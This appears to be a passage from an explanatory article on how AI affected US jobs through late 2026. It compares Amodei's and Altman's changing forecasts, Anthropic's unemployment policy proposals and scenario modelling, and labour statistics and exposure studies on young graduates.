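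Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law and the Jevons paradox. Amdahl's law, from computer science, is that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, output per worker can rise at most tenfold, however fast the AI is. The Jevons paradox is that using a resource more efficiently can increase total use of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed this in the 19th century, when better steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Similarly, cheaper legal work could bring in so many new clients that law firms need more lawyers.

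Whether this happens depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, which economists measure by the elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is constant, the quantity sold is proportional to the price raised to the power −*e*. Suppose output per worker rises tenfold and prices fall to a tenth. The quantity sold then rises by a factor of 10^*e*. Because each worker produces ten times as much, employment changes by a factor of 10^*e* ÷ 10, or 10^(*e* − 1).

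| Elasticity *e* | Sales multiplied by | Employment multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 3.2 |

The same technology can therefore triple employment in one occupation and cut it by two thirds in another. Demand for payroll work is nearly fixed, so that work probably belongs near the top of the table, and software may belong near the bottom.

The calculation assumes that AI costs nothing to run, that wages don't change, that companies pass the whole saving on to customers, and that *e* stays constant throughout a huge fall in price. If companies kept part of the saving and prices fell only to a fifth of their original level, employment at *e* = 1 would halve instead of holding steady. The calculation also assumes that people keep doing the last 10% of the work, which Amodei doubted in January when he wrote about AI filling the gaps.

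Amodei qualified his argument by saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, and that straining a system more than usual can produce "weird behaviors and this big disruption". If output per worker rose tenfold in two years while sales only tripled, employment would fall to 30% of its old level, even in an occupation where demand would eventually catch up.

Amodei's remarks in May differed from his earlier writing mostly in emphasis, though Lichtenberg presented them as a change of narrative. Amodei had used the same 90% example in his January essay, as the middle stage of the farming story, before explaining why he expected AI to go further. He had also written that companies can use AI to do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same number, a choice he described again in New York. Dimon was more confident that capitalism is good at "recreating jobs", though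 he admitted that US aid for workers hurt by the North American free trade agreement had failed because it was too hard to get.

### Altman's change of mind

Three weeks later, on 26 May, Altman spoke by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026), he said OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". He no longer expected "the kind of jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies talk about.

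This admission is hard to reconcile with Altman's public statements in June 2025, when he rejected Amodei's forecast and said he expected entry-level workers to do best. He may have been more worried in private, or he may have forgotten how optimistic he had sounded.

Altman explained his mistake by describing how he had let an AI answer his email and Slack messages, signing itself as Sam's AI. He found that people care about dealing with a person, and went back to answering some of the messages himself. He concluded that many jobs have a "human part" that AI won't replace.

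The story is weak evidence for a claim about the whole labour market, because people who write to the head of OpenAI want to hear from him in particular, while someone who asks a bank about a lost card mostly wants it replaced. Altman had said in 2025 that AI could already do everything a human customer support agent does. He gave no job figures in Sydney. His host was among the companies that had announced they were replacing some jobs with AI. He also allowed that he could be wrong again, saying of the danger to jobs he used to warn about that "it still may" arrive.

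In July Altman went further on the podcast *Relentless*. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*, quoted him as saying that technology has never delivered the four-hour work week and that he doesn't expect AI to change that. He thought people would be "much busier" than they expected, and would complain about it but secretly be happy. This is almost the opposite of Musk's prediction that work will become optional. Tangermann objected that AI is already making employees work harder and burn out. Altman's prediction also covers only people who have work, and unemployment could still be high if companies give the work of dismissed staff to those who remain.

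In August, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that AI builders had spent years discussing extinction and lost jobs without explaining the benefits well (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*, 2026). Many people thought he meant Anthropic, though he named no rival. He also predicted "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses" ever seen.

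### Anthropic's plans for higher unemployment

In June, a month after his remarks beside Dimon, Amodei returned to the gloomier view. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there is "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. A footnote adds that the pace of AI may overwhelm both the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage. Amodei said he wanted to prevent job losses and wasn't trying to be a "prophet of doom". Unlike his January essay, this one doesn't say what share of jobs would be lost or by when, so its forecast is much harder to prove wrong.

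Amodei wants governments to gain time by slowing job losses and supporting the people affected. In the policy framework accompanying the essay, Anthropic proposed responses for three levels of US unemployment. At about 5%, the government would expand investment accounts that give citizens a stake in the economy, top up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs, and give tax credits to companies that retain and redeploy staff. At about 10%, the bottom of Amodei's 2025 range, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically and pay for basic needs when the insurance runs out.

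If unemployment rose above historical peaks, the government would have to replace the incomes of a large part of the workforce for years. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this case, but lists possibilities such as universal basic income and higher taxes on capital gains. The token tax Amodei proposed in 2025 is now one of several options, and no longer has a specified rate of 3%. Anthropic committed $350 million in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay. Of this, $200 million is for policy research and $150 million is for a fellowship programme for people early in their careers.

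At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support government rules and incentives that control how fast companies displace workers. It wants these to apply to every company, because one that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to the others. Relying on the unemployment rate may trigger such rules late, since it leaves out young people who give up looking for a first job. Anthropic recognizes part of this problem and recommends also watching labour force participation, wages and underemployment.

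In September Anthropic added numbers to these possibilities in *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive page based on the paper by Korinek and colleagues. In the paper's extreme scenario, employment in cognitive occupations falls by 21.5% between mid-2026 and 2030, and those workers' wages end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Jassem (2026) put the job loss in the headline of *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*. If junior posts made up 43% of these jobs and bore the whole loss, half of them would disappear, so Amodei's forecast for entry-level work would roughly match the most severe of his own economists' scenarios.

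In the mildest scenario, which Anthropic calls "modest," AI has about as much economic effect as the internet. In the middle, "substantial" scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but companies don't use it for everything it can do. Unemployment stays low. But according to 鲍 (2026), in *Anthropic又发文：AI时代的经济会是什么样子？*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, office workers' wages stagnate while other workers' wages rise.

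Anthropic also surveyed more than 10,000 Americans in August about what they expected AI to do, and put their answers into the model. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* reported that the typical answers produced unemployment of around 5%, and that about 10% of people's answers matched the extreme scenario. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reported that the economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, though an unrelated shock could hide the early signs.

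Amodei discussed the pace of AI again on 6 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) paraphrased him as saying that risks to employment may constrain how fast the US deploys AI. In a post on X that day, he also opposed a pause in AI development by the US alone. He thought the chances of China joining a global pause were "very low" but wrote that "we should try", as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported. He wants a development pause mainly to give safety researchers time, whereas slower deployment would protect jobs from existing models.

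### Explanations for the softer tone

In May, Lichtenberg offered two explanations for Amodei's hopeful remarks. Either Amodei had changed his mind because of new evidence, or talk of a bloodbath had become too damaging while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and facing uncertain regulation.

Altman says he changed his forecast because of new evidence, and this explanation has some support. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. That is evidence against forecasts of large losses by mid-2026, which Altman says he expected. It is much weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast, because he wrote in January that the losses probably hadn't started.

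Both companies were also planning to go public. When Altman spoke in Sydney, OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for a listing that could value it at $1 trillion, and Anthropic's shares went on sale on 19 November. A listing gives a company a reason to avoid frightening the public and regulators, but also a reason to tell investors that AI will do much of the world's paid work, because that would be an enormous market. The first motive does not fit Amodei's timing well, since he warned of enduring job loss five months before Anthropic's listing and raised the risk to jobs again less than three weeks after it.

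Public hostility better explains why Altman restated his forecasts, since he complained in August about how frightening the industry had made AI sound. It may also explain why Amodei now stresses that Anthropic does not want people to lose their jobs. But Amodei noted in his June essay that people in the industry had begun to say AI needs "better marketing", and wrote, "I reject this framing completely." He thinks people worry because the risks are real, and that he has a duty to keep describing them.

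## What US job figures showed by late 2026

### Unemployment, participation and recent graduates

US unemployment was slightly lower in late 2026 than when Amodei gave his warning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government agency that compiles the figures, first reported a rate of 4.2% for May 2025. It reported 4.0% for November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). *The Employment Situation* (2026), the bureau's report for October, noted that the rate had stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% since March.

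Although unemployment fell in November, employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the labour force shrank by 178,000. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reported that the participation rate, which is the labour force as a share of people aged 16 and over, was 61.8%. It had been 62.3% in August 2025.

The drop of half a percentage point in labor force participation could include some people who lost their jobs and gave up looking for work, but not very many. It amounts to about 1.4 million people, and counting all of them as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate only to about 4.8%. Many of them have probably retired. In October, only 448,000 people had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them, about as many as in August.

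Recent graduates are having a harder time. The New York Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, tracks people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. The table combines its figures with later ones from FingerLakes1.com's *College graduate unemployment eases, but many still work in jobs that don’t* (2026).

| Period | Unemployment among recent graduates |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | 3.6% |
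| Third quarter of 2025 | 5.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 5.7% |
| March 2026 | 5.6% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5.2% |

Another 42.5% were underemployed in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they had jobs that don't usually require a degree. That share was the same at the end of 2025, when it was the highest since 2020.

There are so few of these graduates that entry-level hiring can get much worse while the national unemployment rate hardly changes. If 8 million of them are in the labour force, the rise in their unemployment rate from 3.6% to 5.2% amounts to about 130,000 people, which adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the national rate.

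Job counts by industry are mixed. Professional and business services added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. This sector includes law and consulting, two of the fields in the Axios warning. The information industry, which includes publishing, broadcasting and data processing, lost 23,000 jobs in August 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Neither figure separates junior from senior staff.

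### Comparing occupations by AI exposure

To find effects that the national unemployment rate hides, economists compare occupations by their AI exposure, which measures how many of their tasks AI can do or is already used for. If AI is destroying jobs, unemployment should rise faster among highly exposed workers such as programmers than among less exposed workers such as cooks, while a general slowdown should hurt both. The comparison is imperfect because other shocks can also affect the two groups differently. Covid-19, for example, hit less exposed workers harder because more of them work in person.

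In a study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) built their measure of occupations' exposure to AI from O*NET, a government database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. They used ratings from earlier research to identify tasks that a language model could make at least twice as fast, then checked which of those tasks people were doing with Claude at work. Tasks that Claude fully automates get full weight, and tasks where it only assists get half. If a worker spends 40% of the day on automated tasks and 20% on assisted ones, the occupation's exposure is 40% plus half of 20%, or 50%.

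Computer programmers had the highest exposure, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had no measurable exposure. A model could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but use of Claude covered only 33%. Because the usage data come only from Claude, the measure misses work that people do with ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot.

Massenkoff and McCrory then compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure, using the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the change was not statistically significant.

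They estimated that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. A "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%, would therefore be visible. If employers dismissed the most exposed tenth of all workers, unemployment would reach 43% in the exposed group and 13% nationally. The result rules out large job losses so far, but the method could miss an effect of half a percentage point.

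The method can also miss AI's effects in two ways. The survey classifies unemployed people by their previous job, so a graduate who has never had one belongs to neither group. Displacement can also spread from one group to the other. If a dismissed accountant takes a café job that would otherwise have gone to a barista, the unemployed barista is counted in the group that AI is assumed not to affect.

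### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of harm comes from the records of ADP, a payroll processor. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers remained stable.

Reason cited this Stanford study for a fall of 6%, which is the drop in the number of young people in the most exposed jobs. The 16% figure is the fall relative to young people in less exposed jobs, after allowing for shocks that affect a whole firm. For example, if a firm's exposed junior jobs shrank by 8% while its other young staff grew by 10%, the relative fall would be about 16%.

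The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of augmenting it. Employers adjusted mainly by employing fewer people, and pay changed little. This fits Amodei's account, in which hiring falls first and junior workers suffer most. It counts against Altman's June 2025 expectation that entry-level workers would do best.

Massenkoff and McCrory found weaker evidence of the same pattern. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though this was only just statistically significant. They found no such fall among workers over 25. Some of the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their old ones, found different work or gone back to university.

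In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at the summer of 2026, when they thought AI might first be common enough at work to hurt a graduating class. Among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, unemployment didn't spike compared with the previous four summers. It also didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

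Fairlie and Wu cite several studies that find sizeable declines for young workers, including a 2026 version of the Stanford paper, and others that find little effect. Their own result doesn't contradict the Stanford paper's, for two reasons. First, a graduate who can't get a job as a junior programmer and works in a shop instead is employed in their data, but is missing from the exposed occupation in the Stanford paper's payroll records. Second, much of the decline that the Stanford economists measured happened during the earlier summers that Fairlie and Wu used for comparison.

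### The hiring slowdown since 2022

Young people would be struggling even without AI, because US employers have been hiring little since 2022. McCrory called this the largest cooling of the labour market on record outside a recession, according to 新智元, a Chinese technology news outlet. Employers have also laid off few people, so the slowdown mainly hurts those who don't yet have a job.

The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, blames this slowdown for graduates' difficulties. Its *Class of 2026* reports that hiring is weak across industries, including those that employ few young graduates. The information industry, which may be more exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. Earlier figures also suggest a broad cause. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Washington research group EIG, reported that unemployment had risen by 0.94 percentage points even among the fifth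 of workers least exposed to AI.

Some of young graduates' difficulty in the job market began before ChatGPT. Cleveland Fed researchers found that their advantage in unemployment over people without a degree has been shrinking since 2008, HR Dive reported. Remote work may also have contributed, because new staff are harder to train from a distance. The average unemployment rate for graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic to 3.7% between 2022 and 2025. New York Fed researchers attributed 64% of the increase to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for Youth Unemployment as Low-Hire, Low-Fire Job Market Continues*.

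A general slowdown explains why young people are struggling to find work, but not why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that junior jobs exposed to AI did worse than other junior jobs, even after they controlled for shocks to each firm. Remote work is a better rival explanation, since people can do many of the exposed jobs from home. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking graduates' unemployment in 2026 to occupations that allow remote work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap when they left out those occupations, and when they left out technology firms. The slowdown probably explains most of the weakness in the graduate job market, with AI adding a smaller effect in particular occupations.

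### Employers' AI spending and the layoffs they blame on AI

Headcount rose by 10.2% at US companies that spent more than $30 per employee a month on AI, according to *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The figure comes from data on about 22,000 companies tracked by Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, and Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data. The increase doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because companies that are already growing have more money to spend on new tools.

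The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had eliminated a net total of about 16,000 US jobs a month over the previous year, or about 192,000 over the year, equal to about 0.1% of the labour force. Young and entry-level workers bore most of the loss. At this pace, adding the roughly 10 million unemployed people needed to reach the bottom of Amodei's range would take more than 50 years. His forecast therefore requires displacement to speed up greatly, which he expects as AI improves.

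Layoff announcements look more dramatic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts, found that employers had blamed AI for nearly 50,000 cuts, 华尔街见闻 reported in July 2026. These counts are weak evidence of jobs lost to AI, because employers choose which reason to give. A company that hired too many people or is losing customers may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient.

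Even when a company honestly cites AI as the reason for job cuts, AI may not be doing the work. Andy Challenger, a workplace expert at the firm, said companies were moving money from wages to computing power and servers. In that case, the cuts result from AI's cost rather than its ability. About half of the companies that had cut customer service jobs because of AI were already planning to hire people again, as the automated service wasn't good enough. The counts can also understate AI's effect, since they leave out junior posts that a company never advertises.

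### McCrory's one-year forecast

In July 2026, Peter McCrory, then Anthropic's head of economics, drew on much of this evidence in an essay on X. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there was roughly one job opening for every unemployed person. He had updated the comparison he made with Massenkoff and, as Lichtenberg reported, still found no sign that workers whose tasks Claude often automates were doing worse relative to others than before. Advertisements for software engineering jobs had been recovering since May 2025 and had risen faster than the average for other jobs. McCrory accepted that hiring of young people in exposed occupations had weakened, but thought there was too little evidence to blame AI alone.

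His explanation is that every job still contains work that AI can't do. Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the O*NET database. The remaining tasks can limit the gains from AI, as in software development. According to 新智元, McCrory cited data in which AI coding agents increased the lines of code by 10 to 20 times, but software releases rose by only 30% and people used the resulting apps no more than before. Testing, design and decisions about what to build still depended on people.

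This helps explain the lack of mass unemployment, but it doesn't guarantee future jobs, since employers may need fewer people for the remaining tasks. McCrory gave another reason at a Harvard forum in September, speaking as Anthropic's chief economist. He said large companies must reorganize their data and the way they work before AI helps them much, 赵颖 reported in 华尔街见闻. If slow adoption is protecting jobs, that protection will weaken as companies catch up.

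"I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," McCrory wrote in July, at least not because of AI. He said he would change his mind if unemployment rose faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others, or if human expertise began to make less difference to the results people get from AI agents.

McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030, so both could be right. The figures so far are evidence against a gradual rise. If unemployment had been climbing steadily from 4.2% in May 2025 towards 10% in May 2030, it would have been about 5.9% by November 2026, almost two points above the actual rate. A late, sudden rise is still possible. If the rate is still about 4% in July 2027, it would have to rise six points in less than three years to reach 10% by May 2030. It rose five points in about two years during the Great Recession.
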